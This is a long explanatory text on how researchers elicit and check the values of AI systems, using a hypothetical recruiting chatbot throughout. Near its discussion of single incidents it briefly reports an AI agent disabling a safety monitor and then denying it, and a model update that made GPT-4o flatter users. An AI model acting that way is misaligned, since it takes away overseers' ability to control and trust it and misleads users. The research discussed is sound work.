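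Sixteen of the 18 designers had trouble turning their value into anything concrete. One started with creativity and, after several attempts to explain it to ChatGPT, decided they meant the ability to connect distant ideas. Explaining a value to a chatbot may help people define it, but the chatbot's replies may also influence the definition. Another designer could no longer tell where their own values ended and ChatGPT's began. The researchers describe tensions between the values in the tool, the designer's own values and those the new product should serve. They saw 13 designers accept suggestions too early because these sounded technically expert and seemed to match the chosen value.

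The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what would be right. One rejected a suggestion for giving users control because it created "the appearance of choice without real agency". Interviewers may therefore learn more by asking what would make a system unacceptable than which values it should serve.

Some conflicts do not appear in the sketches. One designer who had chosen sustainability drew a system that would probably need continuous data collection and retraining, but left out the computing this would take. Limiting each person to one value probably made such conflicts easier to miss. The researchers also did not standardise the tools or model versions, so they cannot say whether a designer who gave in to one model's suggestions would have resisted another's.

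### Praying with AI

Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, asked eight Korean Christians in their twenties to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks, and interviewed them before and after, without giving them a list of values. They inferred four values from the diaries and interviews: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity, by which they meant sincerity and a genuine connection with God. Only serenity has a close counterpart, calmness, among the twelve values on Friedman and Kahn's list.

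One participant, curious about the subject, tried a prayer assistant based on ChatGPT. It wrote a whole prayer about his situation, which he found unsatisfying because he needed time to work through the experience himself. He preferred a Bible application that asked him questions. A general-purpose model can ask questions too, so his complaint was about having the prayer written for him and is little evidence about the model.

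Kwon and colleagues then invented four systems and showed illustrated descriptions of them to 21 Korean Christians, including five from the diary study. *Daily Thankful* would search a person's messages, photos and other data for things to be grateful for. *Prayer of the Past* would print old prayers at seemingly random moments. *Question for Your Prayer* would ask probing questions, and *Prayer of the Other* would show related prayers by other people.

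The main tension was between getting help with prayer and keeping control of it. Several participants thought looking for reasons to be grateful was part of praying, so a system that found the reasons for them would take away some of what they valued. Participants also disagreed about *Question for Your Prayer*. One woman expected to tell it things she could not easily tell other people, which would make her prayers more honest. Another thought using AI might turn prayer into asking advice from someone other than God.

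Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice. Yet 14 of the 21 participants said they were willing to use *Daily Thankful*, more than for any other system. This was despite much of the criticism about authenticity being directed at it. Participants may have wanted help with gratitude despite their reservations, or may have been polite about a hypothetical service. Trying a working system might also change people's minds, as with the screen that showed the plaza.

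The study also suggests that people may sometimes welcome a system they cannot explain. If the system shows someone one of their old prayers for no obvious reason, they are free to find a meaning in it, as some of the diary writers did with chance remarks and Bible verses. The officials who discussed Watson saw the same lack of explanation as a danger. These attitudes are about particular uses of AI, not AI in general. Even in prayer, one participant worried that an old entry might bring back a traumatic memory.

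### Tracing a disagreement to facts or values

As with patients' online records, people who disagree about AI may share values but expect different things to happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a study whose first version appeared in December 2025, developed a way to tell. They collected nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, and used language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks into premises. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The method distinguishes five kinds of premise, which the recruiter's chatbot can illustrate:

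- factual: "The summaries leave out the reasons for career breaks."
- forecast: "Next year's version will include them."
- causal: "Reading summaries makes recruiters reject more carers."
- definitional: "Reading a summary doesn't count as reading a CV."
- evaluative: "It is wrong to reject someone whose CV nobody has read."

The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true. They marked a disagreement as a root if it did not depend on any other, and as derivative if settling a root disagreement would make it disappear.

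Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. According to Koçak and colleagues, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, the chatbot entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagree about the value of AI companions. Huberman does not dispute that an AI companion can make people less lonely, but he doubts that it provides the good that human company does.

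The same pattern appears across the larger debates. On existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements but 29% of premises, and forecasts made up 26% of root disagreements but 11% of premises. Evaluative claims made up 11% of root disagreements and 17% of premises. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. On human relationships, evaluative claims made up a third of disagreements and a quarter of premises, but the difference was not statistically significant.

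These results are a reason for caution in interpreting the debate over morality that Anthis and colleagues describe. An analyst might record "safety" as the value of a person who wants to slow AI down and "progress" as the value of one who wants to speed it up, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe and only one expects it. The dispute over prayer looks more like the one between Kuyda and Huberman. A survey could show that people feel calmer after talking to a chatbot, but it could not settle whether they had prayed.

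Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to supply 42.5% of the evaluative premises. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. However, accepting a plausible reconstruction is easier than arriving at it independently, and the reviewers did not check the later sorting of disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months and still differed mainly over causes and forecasts. This makes it less likely that the models overlooked a conflict of values.

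Podcast guests are an unusual population, and they were not all talking about the same AI. The study compares the investor Ray Dalio with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the future of jobs, although Dalio appeared more than 300 episodes earlier. An analyst who can interview people can also test a suspected root by asking "would you still object?" questions like those for the Uppsala physicians.

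### Fixing the version, the task and the population

The analyst should decide which version of the recruiter's chatbot to study before writing questions about it. This means recording the product, the model, the dates of use and anything the insurer has added, such as standing instructions or access to its files. The analyst should also hold the interviews close together and ask each person when they last used the chatbot.

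The task should be as narrow as "summarising CVs to decide whom to interview". If the question is only about "using AI at work", one recruiter may describe summaries and another help with emails, and the analyst may mistake this difference in tasks for a difference in values.

The task determines the population, which would include the insurer's recruiters who summarise CVs this way and the applicants whose CVs they summarised during the same months. Applicants who used the chatbot to write their CVs belong in a separate study, even if some of them are also in this one, because they would be judging the chatbot on a different task.

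With these limits, the results will show little about the model in general. The analyst could learn more by repeating the study with nurses who use the same version to summarise notes at the end of a shift. If recruiters and nurses both worry about who would take the blame for an omission, the concern probably comes more from summarising than from hiring.

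## Checking interpretations against documents, training data and behaviour

Interviews about the recruiter's chatbot would show what people take it to be and what they care about. An analyst can compare their answers with its developer's published principles, its training data, and the text it produces. Researchers have looked for values in all three, usually by labelling samples of text with values such as "fairness".

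### Ethics statements

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven prominent statements about ethical AI published between December 2015 and May 2018. The statements included one by OpenAI, the Toronto Declaration by human rights groups, and the announcement of an ethics board at Axon, which sells weapons and body cameras to police. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark used "frame" to mean a way of presenting a subject that makes some problems and solutions look like common sense and leaves others out. These frames are found in texts, whereas Orlikowski and Gash looked for what groups of people believed.

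The lead author marked up the statements and developed the codes along the way. For example, passages about academic credentials received the code "expertise", which later split into technical and legal expertise. The other two reviewed the results, and the team arrived at seven themes:

- AI concerns everyone, and people can measure its harms objectively.
- Experts should oversee it.
- It is coming whatever anyone does, yet people are responsible for the values in it.
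- Ethical scrutiny belongs to design, and not to business decisions.
- The remedy for bad systems is to build better ones.
- Consulting stakeholders makes decisions legitimate.
- Systems should be open to explanation.

Hardly any statements raised the possibility of not building something. The Toronto Declaration came closest, suggesting that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if they could not reduce its risks. Axon's board had no veto power.

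An omission from a document is good evidence only if one would expect the document to cover the subject. A board on AI in policing could be expected to ask whether the police should have a given system at all. One of the other statements was a set of principles for developers and product managers, who seldom choose their employer's business model, so its omission of that subject is weaker evidence. Greene and colleagues also had no access to the meetings where people drafted the statements, so they could only speculate about why critics were missing from them.

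### Research papers

Researchers reveal values in their papers even when they do not set out to state any. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They counted as a value any property that a paper treated as desirable in machine learning research, including both novelty and justice. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, and added other values as they found them in over 3,500 sentences.

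"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identifies 59 values in the papers it examines. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About 68% mentioned no societal need that the work might meet, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

Researchers write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so the counts are good evidence of what researchers expect their colleagues to reward. The counts are weaker evidence of what researchers care about, since someone who cares about justice might see no place for it in a short paper on optimisation, and weaker still as evidence about any finished product. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the field defines its main values in ways that concentrate power. This conclusion depends more on their interpretation than the counts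 do, although the share of papers with company ties did nearly double between the two periods, to 79%.

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, coded 300 of these statements. Many authors discussed harms such as bias or surveillance, though some mentioned only benefits. Repeating the earlier count on that year's papers would have shown much more discussion of harm, but largely because of the new rule. In a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements and tended to see them as a burden.

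Later work has covered far more papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that fields differ, with researchers in computer vision stressing performance, generalizability and novelty, and those in operating systems stressing efficiency and performance. But they count phrases such as "propose a technique" as expressions of novelty, and researchers may write these out of habit. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods favour values that are easy to spot.

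Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, focus on a single decision, whether researchers use foundation models in medical imaging. They found detailed justifications both for using the models and for avoiding them. An analyst can therefore compare the values these researchers state with what they chose to do.

### Developers' current principles

AI developers now publish principles for their own models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises roughly as follows:

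- *faithfulness to human intent*: understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it
- *harm minimisation*: keeping within firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences
- *honesty and transparency*: being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of
- *human agency*: strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves
- *care*: attending to the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work

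An analyst who coded only the names of values might record "care" as kindness, but under this definition a model could show care by getting a spreadsheet right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had removed or played down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI described what it deleted as style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whether OpenAI dropped a value therefore depends on whether one thinks these were values.

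Counting words would also miss changes in how much authority guidance has. OpenAI expanded its guidance on the side effects of a model's actions but, according to Mowshowitz, also moved it from the top level of authority to one that users can override. The added length alone might suggest that the guidance now matters more.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes giving a model clear rules from cultivating good qualities in it, and aims to give Claude the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well. It is easier to check whether a model has broken a rule than whether it is wise.

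All these principles are evidence of intended values. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The recruiter's employer may also have added its own instructions, which the developer's principles would not mention.

### Preference data

Developers often train chat models on preferences. People or other AI models choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to favour answers like the chosen one. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in three public datasets used for this kind of training. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on human values and sorted what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then gave one label to each of 6,501 exchanges from a dataset published by Anthropic.

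| Category | What it covers | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Facts for immediate practical use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Learning for deeper understanding | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | Obligations to society and at work | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | Conduct towards other people | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Emotional support and compassion | 6.1% |
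| Well-being and peace | Physical, mental and spiritual health | 5.9% |
| Justice and rights | Respect for the rights of people and animals | 3.1% |

They used these labels to train a classifier and ran it on all three datasets. In each, wisdom and knowledge was the most common label (78% of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and 67% of Alpaca GPT-4-LLM), and justice and rights was the least common. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, they accepted 84%.

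Obi and colleagues are concerned that models trained on such data may handle questions of justice badly. The figures do not show this, because of how preference training works. In the usual method, a separate model gives the chosen answer a score *r*₁ and the rejected answer a score *r*₂. Training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer:

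*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so the model learns from how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. In the Anthropic dataset, the two sets hardly differed by category. Information seeking made up 31.71% of the chosen texts and 31.82% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. Differences within pairs may have cancelled out, but overall the raters did not favour either category.

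This is probably because the labels mostly describe what the user asked about, which is the same for both answers. In one of the examples of justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and receives the reply "Are you sure you want to do that?" The question concerns justice, but the reply shows little commitment to it. An audit of what raters preferred would have to label how the two answers differ, for instance that one refused and the other didn't. Obi and colleagues labelled only one answer to each question in the WebGPT and Alpaca datasets, so their figures for these datasets cannot show a preference.

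Reading the exchanges revealed more than counting them. Among the chosen answers, the researchers found a flippant suggestion for making society less beneficial to women, which they had classified under civility and tolerance. A developer could remove such an answer before training, but an analyst studying the recruiter's chatbot would rarely have its training data, and a public dataset is a poor substitute.

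### What models write

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot be certain a model will keep to the values it was trained for, and says it needs to observe them in real conversations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai during one week in February 2025. They defined an AI value as a normative consideration that appears to influence an answer. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading:

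1. A small Claude model judged whether each answer required subjective judgement. "Should I become a vegetarian?" counted as subjective and "What's the capital of France?" did not. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.
2. A larger Claude model listed the values in Claude's side of each conversation, in one to four words each.
3. The researchers used software to group similar labels, and edited the names of the groups by hand.

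"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations with users. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when the user wanted harmful or unethical content.

Many values depended on the task. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a task, *O*, with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated, *E*:

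*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the value's share of all observations and *q* is the task's share. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are "human agency" and 500 of the 10,000 come from discussions of AI ethics. If the two were unrelated, 10 labels would fall in both groups. If 30 do, *r* is about 6.6, well above the study's threshold of 4.33. But only 6% of the labels in those discussions would be "human agency", so a value can be strongly associated with a task and still be rare in it.

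In the data, "human agency" was associated with discussions of technology ethics and "healthy boundaries" with relationship advice. Claude may have given these considerations more weight in those conversations. Or people who discuss AI ethics may bring up human agency themselves, and the labelling model may have recorded the subject of the conversation, as the researchers who labelled the preference data seem to have done.

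The 23.4% figure for helpfulness is also odd, because Claude presumably tried to help in far more than a quarter of the conversations. The figure partly measures how readily the labelling model listed helpfulness as a value. The model's instructions began with a request to look for places where the AI endorsed the user's values and helped achieve them. Huang and colleagues accept that a Claude model might be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude.

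Human reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations and approved 98.8% of the labels. But the reviewers saw the model's labels and reasoning first, so their approval is weaker evidence than independent labelling would have been. Users had submitted the conversations as feedback, so the sample may not have been typical.

A 2026 follow-up covered 309,815 conversations from May of that year. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that the sample was spread evenly over three Claude models and 20 languages. An even spread is good for comparing languages but cannot show how common a value is in ordinary use. Anthropic reduced the thousands of values to four axes, based on which values tend to occur together, such as "warm" and "encouraging". The Decoder reports that these axes accounted for only about 15% of the variation left after allowing for the task, the topic and the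 user's values. Two models could therefore have the same position on all four axes and still differ considerably.

Neither study tested whether Claude obeyed a particular published principle. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned developers' principles into test cases, gave them to the developers' own models and used language models to score the answers. Anthropic's models did best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had published at the time. Because *SpecEval* tested each developer's models against that developer's principles, a company could score well by promising little. Scores also depend on how hard the test cases are. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so a test based on them would reveal little about hard cases.

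Single incidents can show that a model sometimes breaks a principle. Ahmed and colleagues mention an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made it flatter users more, contrary to the company's specification. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent of its own had taken out a safety monitor and later denied it. That is clear evidence of a failure of honesty, but it does not show how often such failures happen.

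### Labels are interpretations too

Labelling data requires interpretation, so labelled data can't be treated simply as the facts against which to check what people say in interviews. Suppose the recruiter's chatbot writes of the applicant, "After three years away, he may need time to readjust." A labelling model might label this "candour", the recruiter might call it "thoroughness", and the applicant might call it prejudice. Each label depends on a view of the sentence's role in the hiring decision.

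High agreement between labellers does not remove the problem, because broad categories make agreement easier and can hide the distinctions an analyst needs. In a trial on 200 exchanges, Obi's team chose one of seven categories for each exchange and scored 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Birhane's team looked for any of 75 values in each sentence before merging some of those values, and scored 0.45 on a version of kappa for the values in each paper.

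As with interviews, an analyst should keep the original wording and have two people label a sample independently. These two people should not see the model's labels. Using a model from a different developer as another labeller would also help, as would showing some of the text to recruiters and applicants. If an applicant finds prejudice in a passage that both models label as candour, the analyst should record both readings, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

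### Working through a disagreement between sources

In an invented case, the developer of the recruiter's chatbot lists human agency among its values. Recruiters tell an analyst that the chatbot makes up their minds for them. The analyst collects the chatbot's answers and finds that its behaviour depends on the task. When recruiters ask about their own careers, it sets out several options and asks what matters to them, but when it summarises a CV, it usually adds a verdict, such as "not a strong match".

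The developer may be honest even if the recruiters are right. The table lists possible explanations and, for each, an observation that would support it over the others.

| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The sources describe different versions | The complaints predate an update, and the old version gives verdicts where the new one does not |
| The insurer's standing instructions ask for verdicts | The verdicts disappear when the analyst removes the instructions and changes nothing else |
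| Recruiters ask for verdicts, and the model puts their request first | Verdicts follow "Is he any good?" but not "Summarise this CV" |
| Training did not carry the principle over to this task | Verdicts continue in the current version after a neutral request and without the insurer's instructions |
| The developer and the recruiters mean different things by agency | Shown the same summary, the developer's staff say a reasoned verdict helps people choose, and recruiters say it chooses for them |
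| The recruiters are really objecting to their workload | Recruiters with time to open every CV do not complain, although they receive the same summaries |
| The labels are wrong | People who label the summaries without seeing the model's labels find few verdicts |

Checking the versions and labels first makes sense, because a mistake in either would make the other comparisons unreliable. The analyst can then run the same 200 CVs with and without the insurer's instructions, using a neutral request each time. If 140 summaries contained a verdict with the instructions and 20 without them, the instructions would account for most of the verdicts, and the insurer could remove those instructions. The other 20 would be for the developer to address, unless its staff regard a reasoned verdict as support for human agency.

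Several explanations can be true at once. The insurer may have asked for verdicts because recruiters were overworked, and overworked recruiters may have less time to question those verdicts. The chatbot's records would show the verdict but not whether the recruiter then opened the CV. To find that out, the analyst would have to check the applications system or watch her work. If she didn't open it, the analyst would have to ask her why.

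## When stakeholders disagree

People may still disagree about what the insurer should do with its CV tool after the analyst has checked the versions, labels and records. They may care about different things, or have rival claims to the same thing, such as a say in the decision. They may also care about the same thing but expect the tool to affect it differently. Knowing the cause helps because research can end a disagreement about facts but will do little when two people both want the final say.

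### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

If the vendor and the applicant both want equally qualified people to have an equal chance, and disagree only about whether the tool marks carers down, the tool should be tested on pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the person has been a carer. Surveys of patients similarly tested the Uppsala physicians' fears about anxiety. Both sides should agree in advance what result would change their minds, because otherwise the losing side can always find fault with the test.

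No experiment can show that the recruiter's time matters more than the applicant's wish to be heard. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) advise handling conflicts between different values by looking for something that people can accept for different reasons. Their example is a system that runs a home's water heater and dishwasher at off-peak times. One person may want it to save money and another to save energy, and they needn't agree on which is more important. The insurer might similarly introduce a short application form with a question about career breaks. The recruiter could accept it because a form is quicker to read than a CV, and the applicant because it asks about the break. The agreement would last only as long as both reasons did. If applicants started writing long answers, the form would no longer be quick to read, and the recruiter would want the question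 removed.

Friedman and Hendry prefer to call conflicts between values "tensions" rather than "trade-offs", because designers who expect to sacrifice one value may not look for a way to keep both. For instance, an office network with no internet connection can give people both privacy and security, but it also keeps them from reaching anything online outside the office.

If nobody can find an acceptable solution, Friedman and Hendry suggest pausing to allow time for better ideas or a change in circumstances. This is good advice before anyone has built a system, but the CV tool is already in use. Pausing the discussion would leave it running and disadvantaging applicants unless the insurer suspended it too.

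Some conflicts between values have no solution. In the part on value tensions in Friedman and colleagues' 2021 article on challenges for value sensitive design, Christiane Grünloh, Naomi Jacobs and Ibo van de Poel note that liberty and equality are sometimes incommensurable, which means roughly that they can't be compared on a common scale. Somebody then has to choose between them, and should at least say what they are giving up.

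Grünloh and her co-authors also describe conflicts within a single value, as when respecting one person's autonomy interferes with another's. The recruiter wants to decide how she reads applications, and the applicant wants to decide whether software scores his. They already agree that autonomy is important, so dividing the decisions between them would be more useful than arguing for it. The applicant could choose whether the tool sees his CV, and the recruiter could choose whom to interview, as long as she didn't put everyone who opted out at the bottom of the pile.

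Other claims are harder to reconcile. If 400 applicants each want ten minutes of careful reading, the recruiter needs almost 67 hours. The insurer could give everybody one minute or draw lots for longer readings, but it can't determine which is fairer from facts about the software.

### Value dams and flows

Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and two colleagues introduced a method for choosing among design options in a study published in 2007. As Friedman and colleagues describe it in their survey of methods, designers remove the options that even a small share of people strongly oppose, which they call value dams, and then favour options that many people like, which they call value flows. In practice this involves four steps:

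1. List the options, including rules for using the system as well as technical features.
2. Ask stakeholders how they feel about each one, and distinguish strong objections from mild ones.
3. Set a threshold and drop every option that a larger share of people strongly oppose.
4. Give priority to the remaining options that a good share of people find appealing.

Researchers have typically set the threshold for a dam at around 7 to 10%, though Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open question. A low threshold protects small groups who have a lot at stake. Tamara Denning and colleagues used the method to choose among security measures for implanted heart devices. They showed patients rough models, including a bracelet with a password printed on it and a tattoo of the password as a barcode. If one patient in ten could not bear to be tattooed, a low threshold would count against the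 tattoo even if the other nine didn't mind it.

Miller's team worked on CodeCOOP, an internal web application at Microsoft Research where employees could share code and answer each other's questions. Organisations often fail to get people to use such systems, partly because a few people do most of the contributing while many benefit. Contributors and people who ask questions may also worry about their reputations. The team listed possible features, such as anonymous posts and public usage statistics, and management policies, such as counting contributions in performance reviews, then surveyed employees about both.

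The team used the method to find a combination of features and policies that balanced privacy, anonymity and reputation. Because contributors bore most of the burden and benefited little, the team designed the system mainly to suit them. According to Friedman and Hendry, the unit for which the team designed CodeCOOP adopted it successfully, and management then decided to release it. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method, since the unit might also have adopted a system whose features employees had chosen by majority vote, and Friedman helped to develop the method herself.

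The definition of a flow has changed over time. The University of Washington's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods*, an early description of the project, defines flows as features or policies that support people who might otherwise gain little from the system. The 2017 survey of methods defines a flow as an option that a good percentage of people find appealing. Designers using the early definition would look for ways to help contributors even if most employees were indifferent, while those using the later one could overlook contributors in favour of whatever was popular.

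The early description also explains that a small group should have a veto because its objections could be enough to stop people from adopting the system. Engineers who disliked CodeCOOP could decline to use it, but applicants who dislike the CV tool can't stop the insurer from using it. A company that cared only about adoption would therefore have little reason to count the applicants' objections.

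### A worked example

Suppose the analyst asks 40 of the insurer's recruiters and managers and 160 recent applicants about four possible changes to the CV tool. In these invented results, each cell shows the percentage who strongly oppose the change, followed by the percentage who favour it.

| Possible change | Staff | Applicants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject low scorers automatically | 5 / 65 | 45 / 10 | 37 / 21 |
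| Make recruiters read a note from each applicant | 20 / 25 | 0 / 80 | 4 / 69 |
| Show applicants their scores | 15 / 20 | 7.5 / 65 | 9 / 56 |
| Make recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring CVs | 5 / 55 | 2.5 / 60 | 3 / 59 |

The analyst drops any change that more than 7% of people strongly oppose, and recommends the remaining changes that at least half favour. If she counts everyone, she drops automatic rejection and showing scores, and recommends the notes and the random sample. If she raises the 7% threshold to 10% and people's opinions stay the same, she recommends showing scores as well.

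Counting only the staff makes a bigger difference. At either threshold, the analyst would now recommend automatic rejection, which almost half of the applicants strongly oppose, and drop the notes, which 80% of applicants want.

The results for everyone also depend on how many people from each group answer. If *n* staff and *m* applicants answer, and shares *s* and *a* of them strongly oppose a change, the overall share is

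(*ns* + *ma*) / (*n* + *m*)

For the notes, the overall share opposed is (40 × 0.20 + 160 × 0) / 200, or 4%. If 160 staff and 40 applicants had answered, with the same share of each group opposed, it would have been 16%, and the analyst would have dropped the notes.

She could avoid this by applying the threshold to each group separately and dropping any change that either group blocked. Only the random sample would remain. But this would give eight staff members a veto over something that 128 applicants want. In a very small study, a single person could have a veto. One person in twelve is 8.3%, enough to block an option at a threshold of 7% but not at 10%.

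People who know the rule may also exaggerate their objections. The survey has no question about whether the insurer should stop using the tool, so someone who opposes it altogether can only express a view on the details.

### Whether the analyst needs an ethical theory

The eight staff members who strongly oppose the notes may do so because they are overworked, or because they think carers make poor employees and don't want to hear their explanations. Value dams and flows would count both objections equally. Noëmi Manders-Huits raised the general problem in 2011. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) describes her argument that asking stakeholders for their values does not separate what they want from what they should want, so designers cannot tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits, like Naomi Jacobs and Alina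 Huldtgren, concludes that designers need an explicit ethical framework.

*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* groups this objection with two others from the same critics. They argue that designers may claim a moral authority they do not have by obscuring their own part in the process, and that designers have no moral justification for giving up one value to serve another.

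These critics come from within value sensitive design. Huldtgren trained at the Value Sensitive Design Lab, and Jacobs co-wrote the 2021 discussion of value tensions. According to that discussion, an ethical theory could make decisions more transparent and stop designers from relying too much on their own preferences or those of the most powerful group. The discussion leaves open whether value sensitive design needs a theory and who should supply the expertise.

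Friedman and Hendry reply that their definition of a value already emphasises ethics and morality, and that each project can work out what this involves. Some designers may draw on Buddhism, and others on theories about duties or consequences. Friedman and Hendry think it is reasonable to leave this choice open because philosophers still disagree about morality. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the lack of an official theory to their view that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". Friedman and Hendry add that the approach has its own moral safeguards, such as requiring designers to consider indirect stakeholders, which gives moral standing to people whom a project might otherwise ignore.

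This is a good reason not to impose one theory on everybody. But it doesn't help a team tell a prejudice from a moral claim if the team hasn't chosen a theory. Friedman and Hendry concede that they have no principled way to weigh the interests of direct stakeholders against those of indirect ones. They make the designer ultimately responsible for settling tensions between values, even though the designer's own values may be part of the problem.

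Aimee van Wynsberghe's work on healthcare robots is an example of adding a theory. She draws on care ethics, which emphasises relationships and people's needs. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, her framework groups the values of care under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and asks designers to consider the setting, the task, the people involved, and whether the robot assists a human carer or replaces one. The paper suggests that she assumes this will resolve any conflict between values. If so, she is too optimistic. A robot might lift patients more competently than a tired nurse but respond less well to their fear, and the four headings do not establish which matters more.

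The analyst can report that eight members of staff oppose the notes without using a moral theory, but she needs a moral reason to recommend overruling them, and she should state it so that people can dispute it. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, might compare the recruiters' lost time with the benefit to applicants. Someone who believes applicants have a right to explain themselves might require the notes even if the lost time outweighed the benefit. The choice of theory can therefore decide the outcome, as the choice of threshold can.

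### Eliciting values with three moral theories

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* describes a study in Vienna that tested whether moral theories could help people find values. Seventy-one master's students in information systems took introductory courses in utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, then used all three to analyse a technology. Thirty-six worked individually, 24 on an invented smart teddy bear and 12 on an invented app for bicycle couriers. The other 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform, in cooperation with the start-up behind it.

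The students described 1,471 positive and negative effects of the three technologies. Two coders sorted these and found that 1,264 concerned values or virtues.

| Theory | What students considered | Ideas about values or virtues | Different values and virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | The consequences of widespread use for everyone affected | 583 | 78 |
| Virtue ethics | The effects on people's character | 386 | 79 |
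| Deontology | Which personal principles, fit to be universal laws, it would support or harm | 295 | 74 |

The coders identified 113 different values, including 47 virtues. Virtue ethics brought out 44 of these virtues, such as courage in children and punctuality in couriers. Deontology produced the highest share of intrinsic values (those that matter for their own sake), such as freedom and equality, at 56.9% of its ideas. Utilitarianism produced the most instrumental values (those that are means to something else), such as efficiency.

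A review by Jobin and colleagues had identified 11 common values in 84 policy documents on AI. The students' ideas also covered all 11 for every technology, except environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform and transparency for the teddy bear. But about half of the ideas under each theory concerned individual well-being, and only 10.5% of all ideas were purely social. Only one value was environmental, and it came from the idea that delivering food by bicycle instead of car would make the city greener.

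*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* concludes that designers should combine several theories. The results support this as a way to get more varied ideas, since each theory brought out things the others missed. They do not show that theories work better than an ordinary discussion, because there was no comparison group without them. Every student used all three theories, with deontology last. By then students may have been tired or had fewer ideas left, and they often repeated values they had already mentioned, such as privacy.

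The study does little to answer Manders-Huits. At least a third of the participants mentioned productivity or profit in the utilitarian analysis of each technology, and these are the kind of aims she wanted to separate from moral values. The theories helped students think of considerations but did not settle how much each should count. The students were also imagining effects on other people, whose priorities might have been different. A courier, for example, might have told them that punctuality was the company's concern and that a pension mattered more to him.

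### Who can refuse

Even a good moral argument will not help applicants if nobody asks for their views or has to act on them. Whoever commissions the analysis usually has a large influence over whether either happens. The insurer can invite opinions on four changes to its tool without asking whether it should have a tool at all. It can also control access to people, as the hospital in Hangzhou did when it kept researchers from interviewing patients about Watson. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a project's publicly agreed values can help justify including less powerful people. If the insurer had publicly promised fairness to applicants, the analyst could point to that promise when the insurer wanted to leave them out.

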